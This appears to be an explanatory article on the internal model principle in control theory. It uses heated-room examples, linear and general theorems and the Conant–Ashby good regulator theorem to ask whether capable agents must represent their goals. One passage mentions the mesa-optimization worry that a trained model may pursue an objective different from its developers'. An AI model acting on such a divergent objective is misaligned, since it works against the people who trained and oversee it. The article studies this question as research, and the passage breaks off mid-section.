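# Does the internal model principle imply that capable agents must represent their goals?

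## The feedback loop and the question

The internal model principle is a family of theorems in control theory, the branch of engineering and mathematics that studies how to keep a system on target by acting on it. Roughly, a controller that keeps its error at exactly zero, even when the controlled system changes a little, must contain a copy of the process that generates the signals it has to follow or cancel. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved the linear form in the mid-1970s. *Regulation without calibration* (Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues, 2025) calls the principle "a pillar of control theory", and biologists and neuroscientists use it too. More recently, people who work on the theory of artificial agents have taken it up because it seems to bear on an old question in their field, whether a system that reliably brings about some outcome must contain something that represents that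 outcome as its goal.

### A heated room

In a room with an electric heater and a thermostat, the room and heater together are the *plant*, the system to be controlled. The thermostat, which sets the heater's power, is the *controller*, or regulator. The temperature the occupant chose is the *reference*, the signal that the plant's output should follow. Here it stays at, say, 20 °C, so it is a constant reference, or *setpoint*. Cold air outside, sun through the window and visitors' body heat are *disturbances*, which push the room's temperature away from the setpoint.

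Control theorists use the term *exosystem* for whatever generates the references and disturbances. It includes the weather and a timetable that lowers the setpoint at night. The controller has no influence on the exosystem (turning up the heater doesn't change the weather). The standard theory also assumes that the exosystem is *autonomous*, meaning that its next state depends only on its present state. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, compares the exosystem to an orchestra, with the controller and plant as an attentive but passive audience.

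The *regulation error* is the plant's output minus the reference. If the thermostat is set to 20 °C and the room is at 17 °C, the error is −3. A thermostat that measures the temperature and acts on the measurement is using feedback. *Error feedback* is a stricter arrangement in which the outside world affects the controller only through the regulation error. A thermostat using error feedback has no outdoor sensor or weather forecast. Its only input is the error, so it gets no outside signal to act on when the error is zero.

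A heated room shows why zero error is hard to achieve. Suppose it is 0 °C outside and the room loses 100 watts for every degree it is warmer than the outside air. Holding the room at 20 °C then takes 2,000 watts. The simplest controller sets the heater's power in proportion to the shortfall, say 400 watts for each degree below the setpoint. The room settles at 16 °C, where the four-degree shortfall produces 1,600 watts of heat, exactly what the room loses. Raising the response to 1,900 watts per degree brings the room to 19 °C. No finite setting can hold it at 20 °C, because this controller supplies no heat when the error is zero. Ruffini (2025) notes in *The Algorithmic Regulator* that an ordinary on/off thermostat typically leaves the temperature cycling within a band, so its error doesn't settle at zero either.

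An installer could fix this by adding a constant 2,000 watts to whatever the proportional rule gives, so that the room settles at 20 °C. This is *perfect regulation*, meaning that the error goes to exactly zero. But the constant is right only for the heat loss the installer assumed. If someone opens the window a crack and the room loses 150 watts per degree instead of 100, the temperature settles at about 18.2 °C. Engineers would like *robust* regulation (also called "structurally stable" in the control literature), which still holds after small changes in the plant that the controller was not adjusted for.

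The usual remedy is an integrator, a component that keeps a running total of the error over time. The controller sets the heater's power in proportion to this total, so the power keeps rising as long as the room is below 20 °C. The total stops changing only when the error is zero, so if the temperature settles, it settles at 20 °C. With the window ajar, the total climbs higher, until the heater delivers the 3,000 watts that the leakier room needs. This is the "I" in PID (proportional–integral–derivative) control, and Sepulchre and colleagues describe integral control as the reason most industrial controllers exist.

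### What the principle claims

The integrator is the simplest example of an *internal model*, a part of the controller whose own dynamics reproduce those of the exosystem or the control signal needed to cancel its effect. In the heated room, the setpoint and the outdoor temperature are both constants, and a constant signal *w* obeys the equation d*w*/d*t* = 0. When the error is zero, the integrator's running total *z* obeys the same equation, d*z*/d*t* = 0, so it holds whatever value it has reached. This model captures only the fact that the outside signals are constant. It contains no outdoor temperature reading and no description of the window. If the outdoor temperature rose and fell in a regular daily wave, an integrator would not be enough for exact regulation. The controller would need an oscillator with the same period, as Ruffini notes for sinusoidal signals in general.

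The principle turns this design advice into a necessity. In Wonham's informal wording, "a good controller incorporates a model of the dynamics that generate the signals" it has to track. "Good" here means perfect regulation, which is far more than most people would require of a thermostat, and the necessity comes from this strong requirement. *The Internal Model Principle: A Straightforward Explanation*, a 2025 post on the general version of the theorem, gives the intuition. Under error feedback, a controller whose error is zero gets no signal from outside, so its next state can depend only on its present state. But the heater must still deliver the right power at every moment to offset the weather, so the controller has to generate the pattern of the cancelling signal unaided.

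Engineers knew that an internal model was useful long before anyone proved it was necessary. Wonham traces this knowledge to the theory of linear feedback, which grew out of research at Bell Telephone Laboratories and was well developed by the 1930s. Error feedback alone could shrink the final error, but only by responding very strongly to small errors (the 1,900 watts per degree above). Adding an internal model brought the final error to exactly zero with a moderate response, and the error stayed at zero under reasonable changes in the plant.

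The remaining question was whether, conversely, a controller that performs this well has to be built this way. Francis and Wonham showed in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators* (1975) that it does, for linear systems with several inputs and outputs. Robust regulation of these systems requires feedback of the regulated variable and, inside the feedback loop, a suitably duplicated model of the dynamics of the reference and disturbance signals. They followed this paper with *The internal model principle of control theory* (1976) in *Automatica*.

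Wonham's later note separates two easily confused claims. The first is that a controller contains an internal model if it has error feedback and regulates perfectly. The second is that if perfect regulation is also robust, the controller must have both error feedback and an internal model, so the feedback is derived rather than assumed. Both claims also depend heavily on further technical conditions.

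### From what a system achieves to what it contains

The internal model principle can be used to infer something about the insides of a system that nobody designed from its observed performance. In *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience*, Bin, Huang and colleagues (2022) write that engineers mostly use the principle to construct controllers, while biologists and neuroscientists use it to analyse organisms, since a necessary condition gives them an idea of what to look for and where. One of their examples is the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which swims towards chemical attractants and must adapt to step changes in their concentration to do so successfully. A biologist who sees this adaptation has a reason to look for an integrator somewhere in the cell's chemistry.

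Students of agency want the same kind of inference for more complicated systems. It is much easier to observe what a trained neural network does than to work out how it does it, so a theorem that let us infer the mechanism from the behavior would be very useful. An older slogan from cybernetics, Conant and Ashby's 1970 claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, had already encouraged this hope. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (2024), the philosopher Imran Thobani observes that people sometimes cite Conant and Ashby's claim and the internal model principle as mathematical proof that an agent needs an internal model of the world to act optimally, but thinks they don't prove this. Wonham had been more modest, writing that the principle represents only a primitive kind of intelligence and leaving open the questions of learning and real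 problem-solving.

In AI safety, Wentworth (2021), in *Selection Theorems*, uses "selection theorem" for any result about what kinds of agent a selecting process, such as natural selection or the training of a neural network, will favour across some broad class of environments. The most wanted result would settle the question in Wentworth (2022), *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, of whether a system that robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small set of states very probably contains a world model and a search process. Thomas Kwa had offered $5,000 for a precise statement and proof.

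A solution to that problem must show that a system has a particular internal structure. Wentworth doesn't count theorems showing only that a system behaves *as if* it had a model and a goal, because a very different mechanism could produce the same behaviour. For example, an enormous lookup table listing the best move for every situation would perform as well as a planner without planning. A search process in Wentworth's sense is a distinct part of the system that takes in a specification of a problem or goal and returns a plan. So a proof of this conjecture would establish that there is both a search process and some specification of a goal for it to work on.

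The internal model principle looked promising here because it starts from success at a task and draws a conclusion about internal structure. *Seven ways to improve the internal model principle* (2025) came out of an attempt to turn it into a theorem of the form "an optimizer must contain a world model". The post describes agent-like structure as a world model, a search process and some representation of values, and it concludes that the principle as it stands is not much help in deriving these. *Distilling the Internal Model Principle part II* (2025), by another researcher pursuing the same idea, calls the principle a would-be selection theorem. Even the theorem these researchers hoped for would have established only a world model, so the representation of values would have needed a separate argument.

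### Three things an agent might have to contain

If some theorem of this kind does apply to a capable agent, summarizing the result as "the agent must represent its goal" is ambiguous between at least three different conclusions. Examples from ordinary heating equipment are enough to show how they differ.

The theorem might show that the agent contains *a model of disturbance and reference dynamics*, meaning a model of how the outside signals change over time. The integrator is such a model. A boiler on a 24-hour time switch has something similar, because it runs in step with the daily cycle of cold even if the house has no thermometer.

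Or it might show that the agent has *access to a signal of its own error*. An on/off thermostat has this, since the difference between the room's temperature and the setpoint trips the switch. But it has no integrator, and Ruffini says this is why it never quite brings the error to zero.

Or the agent might have to contain *an explicit objective*, an internal criterion it uses to score candidate actions or plans and choose among them. A more advanced heating controller might simulate a dozen schedules for the coming night, score each one for discomfort and fuel use, and run the one with the best score. Changing the scoring rule would make the same machinery heat the house differently. A route planner also has an explicit objective, but it has no error to drive to zero.

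Francis and Wonham's internal model principle concerns a model of outside dynamics and an error signal. Claims about mesa-optimization also require an explicit objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which set out the idea, reserves the word "optimizer" for a system that searches internally among possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". A *mesa-optimizer* is a trained model that itself fits this description, and the worry is that its objective may differ from the one its developers trained it on. An accurate model of the weather and an error signal would not be enough for a network to meet this definition.

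In control theory, the goal is part of the problem's definition. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) defines a regulation problem as an environment, a plant and a set of target states. Whoever poses the problem therefore fixes the target before anything is known about the controller. This leaves open whether the controller must also represent the target, and any argument from good regulation to internal goals depends on the answer.

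## The internal model principle for linear systems

Francis and Wonham proved their theorem for *linear, time-invariant, finite-dimensional* systems. The state of such a system is a finite list of numbers. Each number changes at a rate that is a weighted sum of the numbers in the state and the inputs, and the weights stay the same over time. The regulator problem can then be written as three equations, in which a prime means "rate of change of" and capital letters are matrices of fixed weights.

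- Plant: *x*′ = *Ax* + *Bu* + *Ew*
- Exosystem: *w*′ = *Sw*
- Regulation error: *e* = *Cx* − *Qw*

Here *x* is the plant's state, *u* is the control signal, and *w* is the exosystem's state, which covers both references and disturbances. An error-feedback controller has its own state *z* and obeys *z*′ = *Gz* + *He*, with *u* = *Kz*. The designer chooses *G*, *H* and *K*.

A controller solves the regulator problem if it makes the loop stable and brings *e* to zero from every starting state. The loop is stable if the plant and controller both come to rest when the outside signals are switched off. The controller is also robust if *e* still goes to zero after the plant's matrices change.

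Francis and Wonham proved that the controller needs both feedback of the regulated variable and a duplicated model of the dynamics in *S*. This model is usually called a *p-copy* internal model, because a controller with *p* regulated outputs needs *p* copies of those dynamics. *Controller Design for Robust Output Regulation of Regular Linear Systems* (Paunonen, 2015) gives a modern version, in which a controller that stabilizes the loop regulates robustly if and only if it contains a p-copy. The changes in the plant can be large, as long as the loop stays stable.

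### Three controllers for one room

Take the heated room again, on a colder day, with the plant

*x*′ = −*x* + *u* + *d*.

The room's temperature is *x*, the outdoor temperature is *d* = −10 °C, and the setpoint is *r* = 20 °C. We measure the heater's output *u* in degrees, so that *u* = 30 holds the room 30 degrees above the outdoors. The unit of time is the room's time constant, the time an unheated room takes to lose about 63% of its excess warmth, which we assume is 3.8 hours. When the temperature has settled, *x*′ = 0 and *x* = *u* + *d*, so holding 20 °C takes *u* = 30.

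Under proportional control with *u* = 9(*r* − *x*), the room settles where *x* = 9(20 − *x*) − 10, at 17 °C. Integral control sets *u* = *n*, where *n* is the running total and *n*′ = *r* − *x*. The room then settles at 20 °C, with *n* = *r* − *d* = 30. If the weather warms to 5 °C, *n* falls to 15 and the room returns to 20 °C.

The third controller is open-loop, meaning it does not measure the room's temperature. It reads the setpoint and an outdoor thermometer and sets *u* = *r* − *d*. This is also exact, and it responds to the weather immediately. But suppose the heater is 10% stronger than its data sheet states, so that *x*′ = −*x* + 1.1*u* + *d*. The open-loop controller still sends 30, the heater delivers 33, and the room settles at 23 °C. Integral control lowers *n* to about 27.3 and keeps the room at 20 °C.

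| Controller | Heater as specified | Heater 10% stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional, *u* = 9(*r* − *x*) | 17 °C | 17.2 °C |
| Integral, *u* = *n* | 20 °C | 20 °C |
| Open-loop, *u* = *r* − *d* | 20 °C | 23 °C |

### Why the controller needs the model

Transfer functions make the algebra easier. The Laplace transform replaces "rate of change of" with multiplication by a variable *s*, so each component becomes a ratio of polynomials in *s*, called its transfer function. The values of *s* where the ratio is infinite are its *poles*, and the values where it is zero are its *zeros*. A component with a pole at *s* = 0, such as the integrator 1/*s*, can hold a constant output with no input. If a component has a zero at *s* = 0, a constant input eventually produces no output.

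The room has transfer function *P* = 1/(*s* + 1), and a feedback controller *C* acts on the shortfall *r* − *x* (the regulation error with its sign reversed). The transfer function from reference to shortfall is then 1/(1 + *PC*). For a constant setpoint to leave no shortfall, this function must have a zero at *s* = 0.

For proportional control, the transfer function from setpoint to error is (*s* + 1)/(*s* + 10), which equals 1/10 at *s* = 0. A tenth of the 20-degree setpoint accounts for 2 degrees of the error, and the cold outdoors accounts for the third. For integral control, the transfer function is *s*(*s* + 1)/(*s*² + *s* + 1), which has the required zero at *s* = 0. The open-loop controller has no feedback loop, so its transfer function is calculated differently, as 1 − 1/(*s* + 1) = *s*/(*s* + 1), which also has a zero at *s* = 0.

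The difference appears when the heater is 10% stronger. The open-loop function becomes (*s* − 0.1)/(*s* + 1), and its zero moves to 0.1, because it was at 0 only when two numbers happened to cancel. The integral controller's function becomes *s*(*s* + 1)/(*s*² + *s* + 1.1), which still has a zero at exactly 0. That zero comes from the controller's pole, so the heater's strength doesn't affect it.

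This is most of the necessity proof for one input and one output. Split plant and controller into numerators and denominators, *P* = *N*ₚ/*D*ₚ and *C* = *N*꜀/*D*꜀. The function from reference to shortfall is then

*D*ₚ*D*꜀ / (*D*ₚ*D*꜀ + *N*ₚ*N*꜀).

If the loop is stable, the fraction's denominator is never zero at the pole of a persistent signal, so its numerator must be zero there for the error to vanish. S. H. Żak's handout for a 2018 Purdue engineering course, *The Internal Model Principle*, states that the error in a stable loop vanishes exactly when the reference's denominator divides *D*ₚ*D*꜀.

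That condition allows the plant to supply the pole. A perfectly insulated room, with *x*′ = *u*, is itself an integrator, and plain proportional control would bring it to any constant setpoint exactly. Then a slight draught turns the plant into *x*′ = −0.01*x* + *u*, its pole moves from 0 to −0.01, and a small permanent error appears. So a regulator that has to survive such changes must have the pole in *D*꜀, in the controller. (For a disturbance that enters alongside the heater's output, the top of the fraction is *N*ₚ*D*꜀, so a pole in the plant is no help even before anything changes.)

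The scalar argument is short, and *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, a forum post, reports that a teacher called the result trivial. The argument takes more work for systems with several inputs and outputs. *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (Laakkonen, 2017) defines a robust regulator as one that regulates every plant it stabilizes, and then lets the plant vary over all the plants the regulator stabilizes.

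Written for a single input and output, with θ for the transfer function that generates the reference, the proof goes as follows. Regulation of the original plant means that θ/(1 + *PC*) is stable, so any signal it produces dies away. Regulation of all the other plants forces θ*P*/(1 + *PC*) to be stable as well. Call these two functions *a* and *b*. Since θ = θ(1 + *PC*)/(1 + *PC*), it follows that

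θ = *a* + *bC*.

Neither *a* nor *b* can sustain a signal, so any persistent part of the reference must come from *C*. Laakkonen's proof uses only reference signals, so the model is necessary even if nothing disturbs the plant.

### A daily wave

Now let the outdoor temperature swing by 5 degrees either way, so that *d* = −10 + 5 cos *t*. With a time constant of 3.8 hours, the cycle lasts 24 hours. To keep the room at exactly 20 °C, the heater must deliver *u* = 30 − 5 cos *t*.

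The integral controller can't do this. At this frequency its closed loop passes the disturbance at full strength, so the room swings 5 degrees either way, between 15 and 25 °C. That is worse than leaving the heater fixed at 30, which would give a swing of about 3.5 degrees either way.

By the same divisibility argument, a controller for this weather needs poles at *s* = 0 for the constant part and at *s* = ±*i* for the wave, or ±*i*ω for a wave of frequency ω. One that works is

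*C* = 3 + 1/*s* + 4*s*/(*s*² + 1),

a proportional term, an integrator and an oscillator side by side. Its closed loop has all four poles at −1, so the error dies away quickly. When the error is zero, the integrator holds 30 and the oscillator runs on unaided, supplying −5 cos *t*. If the heater is 10% too strong, both parts shrink by a factor of 1.1 and the error still goes to zero.

This controller has the frequency built in, but not the size of the swing or the hour of the coldest temperature. *Output regulation and internal model principle*, a set of lecture notes from KTH in Stockholm, likewise explains that the exosystem's frequency is fixed, while its amplitude and phase depend on its starting state. The controller acquires the amplitude and phase through feedback.

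The controller must also keep the loop stable, in addition to having the right poles. In an example from the Purdue handout, the plant 1/(*s* + 2) has to track a ramp, a steadily rising reference. The ramp's transform is 1/*s*², so with a single integrator the error settles at 2. A double integrator 1/*s*² satisfies the divisibility condition, but it makes the loop unstable and the error diverges. Replacing it with (*s* + 1)/*s*² keeps the double pole and makes the loop stable.

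Davison (1976), in *The robust control of a servomechanism problem for linear time-invariant multivariable systems*, made this division of labour part of the general result. A "servomechanism problem" is a regulation problem with a reference to follow. Davison showed that every robust controller consists of a *servocompensator*, which holds the copies of the outside dynamics and takes the error as input, and a *stabilizing compensator*, whose only purpose is to stabilize the loop. The servocompensator generalizes the integral controller, and Davison insists that it is quite distinct from an observer, the standard device for estimating a system's hidden state.

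### One copy per regulated output

To see why the number of copies depends on the number of outputs, consider two identical rooms, each with its own heater, under the same constant outside temperature of −10 °C. There is only one outside constant to cancel, so a single integrator seems sufficient. It adds up the shortfalls of both rooms and sends the same signal to both heaters, and both rooms reach 20 °C.

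If the second heater is 10% stronger, the integrator stops at about 28.6, where the two shortfalls add up to zero. The first room is then at 18.6 °C and the second at 21.4 °C, so the average is the intended 20 °C but neither room is. The heaters now need two different signals, 30 and 27.3, and a single running total can't hold both. With one integrator for each room, each total settles at the value its room needs. Davison's servocompensator has this form in general, with one identical subsystem for each output to be regulated.

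Paunonen's exact definition also covers signals such as ramps. If *S* has an eigenvalue *i*ω, the exosystem can produce a wave of frequency ω (or a constant, if ω = 0). The controller's matrix *G* must then have the same eigenvalue, with at least *p* independent chains of states belonging to it, each at least as long as the exosystem's chain. Constants and pure sinusoids have chains of length one, so the controller needs *p* separate integrators or oscillators. A ramp has a chain of length two, so the controller needs *p* double integrators.

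*Reduced Order Internal Models in Robust Output Regulation* (Paunonen and Pohjolainen, 2013) shows that all *p* copies are necessary even if the controller only has to be robust to all arbitrarily small changes of the simplest kind (rank one) in any single matrix of the plant. Earlier state-space proofs had relied on uncertainty about how the exosystem produces the reference, which is odd, since engineers usually know their reference signals accurately.

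But fewer copies may be enough if the changes are known to have a special structure. Suppose both heaters run off the same supply, so they always become stronger or weaker together. Then the single integrator settles at 27.3 and both rooms stay at 20 °C. Paunonen and Pohjolainen work through a case like this with three identical, independent shock absorbers. They start with a one-dimensional controller and enlarge it to cover a chosen set of uncertainties.

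They also found that a change in the plant matters only if it alters the plant's response at the exosystem's frequencies. Heavy furniture that doubles the room's heat capacity, for instance, makes the room warm up more slowly but doesn't change the temperature it settles at, so even the open-loop controller still works. Robustness against changes the designer can't describe in advance therefore requires the p-copy.

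### What happens without robustness

Without a robustness requirement, the general regulator problem doesn't force the controller to contain an internal model. For example, the open-loop rule *u* = *r* − *d* has no state or dynamics, yet its error is zero when the heater is exactly as specified. The error would remain zero under the daily wave, because the outdoor thermometer would measure the wave and the controller would subtract it. The insulated room was a different exception, where the plant itself acted as the integrator.

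Eduardo Sontag points out in *Adaptation Implies Internal Model* (2002) that a system whose output is zero for every possible input regulates perfectly, yet contains nothing that generates those inputs. The principle therefore needs some condition beyond perfect regulation, and Francis and Wonham used structural stability.

Restricting what a controller can measure is another way to force it to contain a model. In *The Algebraic Regulator Problem from the State-Space Point of View*, Schumacher credits Francis with proving in 1977 that a controller must contain a copy of the signal dynamics if it measures only the regulated output, even without a robustness requirement. This is the linear counterpart of the first of Wonham's two claims, which assumes error feedback. Schumacher's own version is slightly more general, but he adds that the principle "does not have to hold" once the controller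 has measurements independent of the regulated output, such as those from an outdoor thermometer. He calls the usual assumption that the measured and regulated outputs coincide "a serious specialization".

The conclusion is also weaker in this case. Error feedback alone forces the controller to contain one copy of the outside dynamics, and the robustness requirement forces the additional copies. The KTH notes give a controller that simulates the plant and exosystem to estimate their states from the error. It solves the version of the problem that has no robustness requirement, and it contains *S* only once, regardless of the number of outputs.

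González and Antsaklis (1989), in *Internal Models in Regulation, Stabilization, and Tracking*, argue that a regulated system always contains an internal model. They show that, even without robustness, the transfer function from the regulated variables to the plant's output contains the model. But they accept that this function needn't appear explicitly anywhere in the loop, and that the model is a property of the controller only in the robust case. Their result therefore supports the intuition that a regulated system as a whole must match its surroundings, although the open-loop controller itself still contains only a subtraction.

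### What the controller has to measure

The theorem requires feedback of the regulated variables, but the controller may measure other variables instead. Robust regulation is possible only under *readability*, which means that a fixed, stable operation can recover the regulated variables from the measured ones. González and Antsaklis write this condition as *y*꜀ = *Qy*ₘ, where *y*꜀ contains the regulated variables and *y*ₘ the measured ones. (This *Q* is unrelated to the one in the regulator equations above.)

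A thermometer marked in Fahrenheit satisfies the condition because the conversion never changes, but a hallway thermometer doesn't if the goal is to control the bedroom's temperature. Suppose the hallway is normally 2 degrees cooler than the bedroom, so the installer uses integral control to hold the hallway at 18 °C and keep the bedroom at 20 °C. If someone leaves the bedroom door open and the gap narrows to 1 degree, the hallway will still be at exactly 18 °C, but the bedroom will fall to 19 °C. Similarly, if the thermometer reads 5% high, integral control brings the reading to 20 °C and the room to about 19 °C. A controller that is robust to changes in the plant can still fail if it measures the error wrongly.

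Davison's existence result has a similar requirement, that the regulated outputs be measurable. It also requires at least as many independent control inputs as regulated outputs, since one heater can't hold two rooms at two separately chosen temperatures. A robust controller exists for "almost all" linear systems that meet both conditions, and for no system that fails either one.

When a controller measures more than the regulated variable, where the internal model must be can depend on the task. Colaneri, Incremona and Mirkin (2023), in *On Internal Model Compensation for General Regulator Problems*, consider an electric motor whose controller regulates the angle of the shaft and measures both the angle and the speed. If the controller has to follow references and reject disturbing torques at certain frequencies despite uncertainty, the part that processes the angle must have a pole at each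 of those frequencies. If it only has to reject the torques, the model may be in the part that processes the speed.

### The remaining assumptions

*Exact zero error* is the assumption most likely to fail in practice. Raising the proportional gain from 9 to 299 would leave the room only a tenth of a degree below its target. If that error is acceptable, the controller needs no integrator, at least in this idealized room, which stays stable at any gain. The theorem places no requirement on what a controller must contain if its error is merely small.

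Perfect regulation also doesn't limit how the error behaves before it reaches zero, as *Robust Decoupled Input Filtering for Internal Model Principle-Based Output Regulation* (2026) notes. If the integral controller above starts with the room at −10 °C and its total at zero, the temperature climbs to almost 25 °C after about 14 hours, then falls back towards 20 °C. Few occupants would call this good control, but it meets the definition of perfect regulation.

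The theorem also assumes that the designer knows the exosystem's dynamics. If the oscillator in the controller built for the daily wave has frequency 1 but the weather has frequency 1.1, a residual swing of about a quarter of a degree either way never dies out, though it may be tolerable. A richer class of signals also requires a larger model. Colaneri and colleagues mention repetitive control, which handles arbitrary periodic signals of a known period but needs an infinite-dimensional model.

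The outside signals have to be *persistent*, so the theorem doesn't require a controller to model disturbances that die out. If an oven warms a room briefly and then cools down, the extra heat leaves by itself, and its effect on any stable loop fades. KTH's notes therefore assume that no part of the exosystem's signal decays, because for decaying signals the problem reduces to stabilization.

The principle does not require *finite dimension*. Paunonen's version covers many systems governed by partial differential equations, and in one of his examples a controller makes the temperature of a two-dimensional plate follow a sinusoid. According to *The linear regulator problem for passive systems with strong stability* (2026), there have been many results for such systems in the last 25 years.

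*Linearity* is harder to give up. A linear heater can deliver any *u*, including negative amounts. If the real heater can deliver at most 25, the room can't get above 15 °C on a −10 °C day, and the integrator's total climbs for as long as the cold lasts. A heater with no upper limit is still nonlinear if its heat output grows with the square of the control signal. To cancel the daily wave, the controller must then send the square root of 30 − 5 cos *t*, which contains waves at two, three and more times the daily frequency. The exosystem produces none of these, so a copy of it is no longer the model the controller needs.

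## The general version and what it means by a model

Wonham's general version of the theorem uses no matrices, only a set of possible states and a function that takes each state to the next, so it covers nonlinear heaters as well as linear ones. Wonham published a theorem of this kind in 1976 and restated it in the 2018 note. Because this version is more general, "internal model" now means something more abstract than an integrator or an oscillator, and critics dispute whether the term still fits.

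### A dial with three positions

Suppose the weather outside the heated room runs through a fixed cycle of mild, cool and cold, changing every eight hours. Holding the room at 20 °C takes 1 kilowatt in mild weather, 2 in cool weather and 3 in cold weather. The controller is a dial whose positions A, B and C give 1, 2 and 3 kilowatts. At the end of each eight-hour period the dial moves on one place if the room was at 20 °C, and otherwise stays where it is. (We ignore the time the room takes to warm up.)

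| Period | Weather | Dial | Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mild | C | too warm |
| 2 | cool | C | too warm |
| 3 | cold | C | 20 °C |
| 4 | mild | A | 20 °C |
| 5 | cool | B | 20 °C |

There are nine combinations of weather and dial position. Whichever one the system starts in, the room is wrong for at most two periods. After that, only mild–A, cool–B and cold–C occur.

To state the theorem, write *X* for the set of joint states of exosystem, plant and controller, and α for the function that takes each joint state to the next. The function γ picks out the controller's part of a joint state, and *K* is the set of joint states with zero regulation error. Wonham takes *X* to be finite and makes four assumptions:

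- *Internal stability:* from every starting point, the system ends up for good in a set *X*₀ of joint states. This set has exactly one member for each exosystem state and moves in step with the exosystem.
- *Perfect regulation:* all of *X*₀ lies in *K*.
- *Error feedback:* while the joint state is in *K*, the controller's next state depends only on its present state.
- *Exosystem detectability:* two different members of *X*₀ never lead to the same endless sequence of controller states.

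The theorem then has three clauses:

1. There is exactly one function α꜀ on controller states with α꜀(γ(*x*)) = γ(α(*x*)) for every *x* in *K*.
2. The same equation holds on *X*₀, where α moves in step with the exosystem.
3. On *X*₀, γ is one-to-one.

So while the error is zero, the controller has its own dynamics, which follow the exosystem's, and each exosystem state corresponds to a different controller state. For the dial, α꜀ takes A to B, B to C and C back to A, as the weather goes from mild to cool, cool to cold and cold back to mild.

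The first clause restates the error-feedback assumption, and the second applies it to *X*₀, which lies inside *K*. To prove the third, suppose two different members of *X*₀ had the same controller state. Their next controller states would also be the same by error feedback, and so would all later ones, which detectability rules out.

Detectability determines how much detail the copy must contain. Suppose it also rains in some periods, on a fixed schedule that makes no difference to the heating. "Mild and wet" and "mild and dry" are then different exosystem states, but the dial goes through the same positions after either, so detectability fails. Wonham therefore replaces the exosystem with its "observable factor", which here means ignoring the rain. The 2025 post *The Internal Model Principle* similarly treats the condition as a rule for labelling states as different only if they eventually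 affect the controller. It adds that any two systems match if each is described so coarsely that it has a single state, and that for some systems the theorem guarantees only this kind of match.

### Deriving the feedback

The dial's mechanism could be replaced with an outdoor thermometer that turns the dial to A, B or C as soon as the weather becomes mild, cool or cold. This is the open-loop controller again, which contained no model in the linear theory, but here it satisfies all four assumptions. Once the room is at 20 °C, position A occurs only in mild weather, so the next position can be worked out from the present one, even though the thermometer moves the dial. The formal condition for error feedback concerns only what mathematically determines the controller's next state, not what causes it.

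Wonham's second assertion, that robust perfect regulation implies both error feedback and an internal model, rules out the controller that uses the outdoor thermometer. Suppose an electrician may have moved all the dial's wires along by one place, so that A gives 2 kilowatts, B gives 3 and C gives 1. The original dial still works. It stays put until the room is at 20 °C and then moves in step with the weather, with A now matching cool weather. The controller that uses the outdoor thermometer still selects A in mild weather, so the room is never at 20 °C.

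In the general argument, Wonham considers a family of altered systems and assumes that internal stability, perfect regulation and detectability hold for every one. He then adds a "crucial" assumption of *rich parameter perturbation*, which means that as the parameters vary, the exosystem and plant states that accompany a given controller state take all their possible values. For the dial, the three possible wirings pair position A with mild, cool and cold weather respectively. Under each wiring, the dial must move to B next to keep the room at 20 °C. The next position therefore can't depend on the weather, and the controller must be autonomous whenever the error is zero. The internal model then follows from Wonham's first assertion.

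Only alterations that preserve the exosystem's dynamics count. If the electrician swaps just the wires to B and C, the dial runs through its powers in the wrong order, and the room is at 20 °C only every other period. Wonham describes a small perturbation as one that shifts the exosystem onto a neighbouring trajectory of the same dynamics. The second assertion requires a class of changes that is large enough to expose any dependence on the outside world but doesn't alter the pattern that the controller copies.

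### The Good Regulator Theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, used a weaker notion of a model. In their theorem, a system *S* takes various states with fixed frequencies, a regulator *R* responds, and the state and response together determine an outcome *Z*. Regulation is successful if the entropy of *Z* is as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and is zero if the outcome is always the same. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulator's response is a function of the system's state.

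Their proof starts by supposing that, in some state, the regulator sometimes gives a response that leads to one outcome and sometimes a response that leads to another. This regulator isn't optimal, because choosing the response that leads to the more common outcome overall more often would make the outcomes less evenly spread and lower the entropy. An optimal regulator may therefore vary its response in a given state only if all the responses lead to the same outcome. Keeping one response for each state and discarding the rest leaves the outcomes unchanged and makes the regulator a function from states to responses.

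The last step of the proof doesn't fully support the title. Suppose that on cold days either an electric heater or a gas fire will bring the room to exactly 20 °C, and the regulator tosses a coin to choose between them. The temperature never varies, so the regulator is optimal, yet its response isn't a function of the weather. Conant and Ashby admit that "not all optimal regulators are models of their regulands" and say that the exceptions are unnecessarily complex. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* points out that the proof shows only that if there is a good regulator, there is also one with a response that is a function of the system's state. Thobani, its author, also doubts that the deterministic regulator is always simpler to build, since removing noise can take extra work. Wentworth later repaired the theorem by having the regulator prepare for many possible tasks.

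Even where the theorem applies, being a function of the system's state is a very weak sense of "model", because a constant is also a function. Thobani imagines a golf green sloped so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the putter's angle. The simplest optimal regulator keeps the putter at, say, 63 degrees. The putter's angle is then a constant function of the hole's location and carries no information about it.

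The theorem also doesn't use a target. Conant and Ashby describe a set of good outcomes, but the proof uses only the entropy of the outcomes. By this measure, a regulator that holds the room at a steady 5 °C is as successful as one that holds it at 20 °C. Thobani reports a reviewer's suggestion that Conant and Ashby may have thought the hard part was keeping the outcome in a narrow range, and that where to put the range was merely a matter of choice.

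Conant and Ashby's view of error feedback was almost the opposite of Wonham's. They called regulation by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior" because an error has to occur before the regulator can respond to it. A cow generates more heat if its blood cools, but ordinarily its skin senses the cold air first and its body responds before the blood cools. The two theories differ because they assume different disturbances. In Conant and Ashby's theorem, disturbances occur with given frequencies but need not follow any pattern in time, so past errors may not help predict the next disturbance. Wonham's exosystem is predictable, so a controller with the right dynamics can use past errors to synchronize with it, after which the errors stop.

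### A model of the whole loop

Much of the dispute about the general theorem concerns its assumptions. Baltieri and colleagues examined each one, using the later version of the theorem that Wonham developed with Hepburn.

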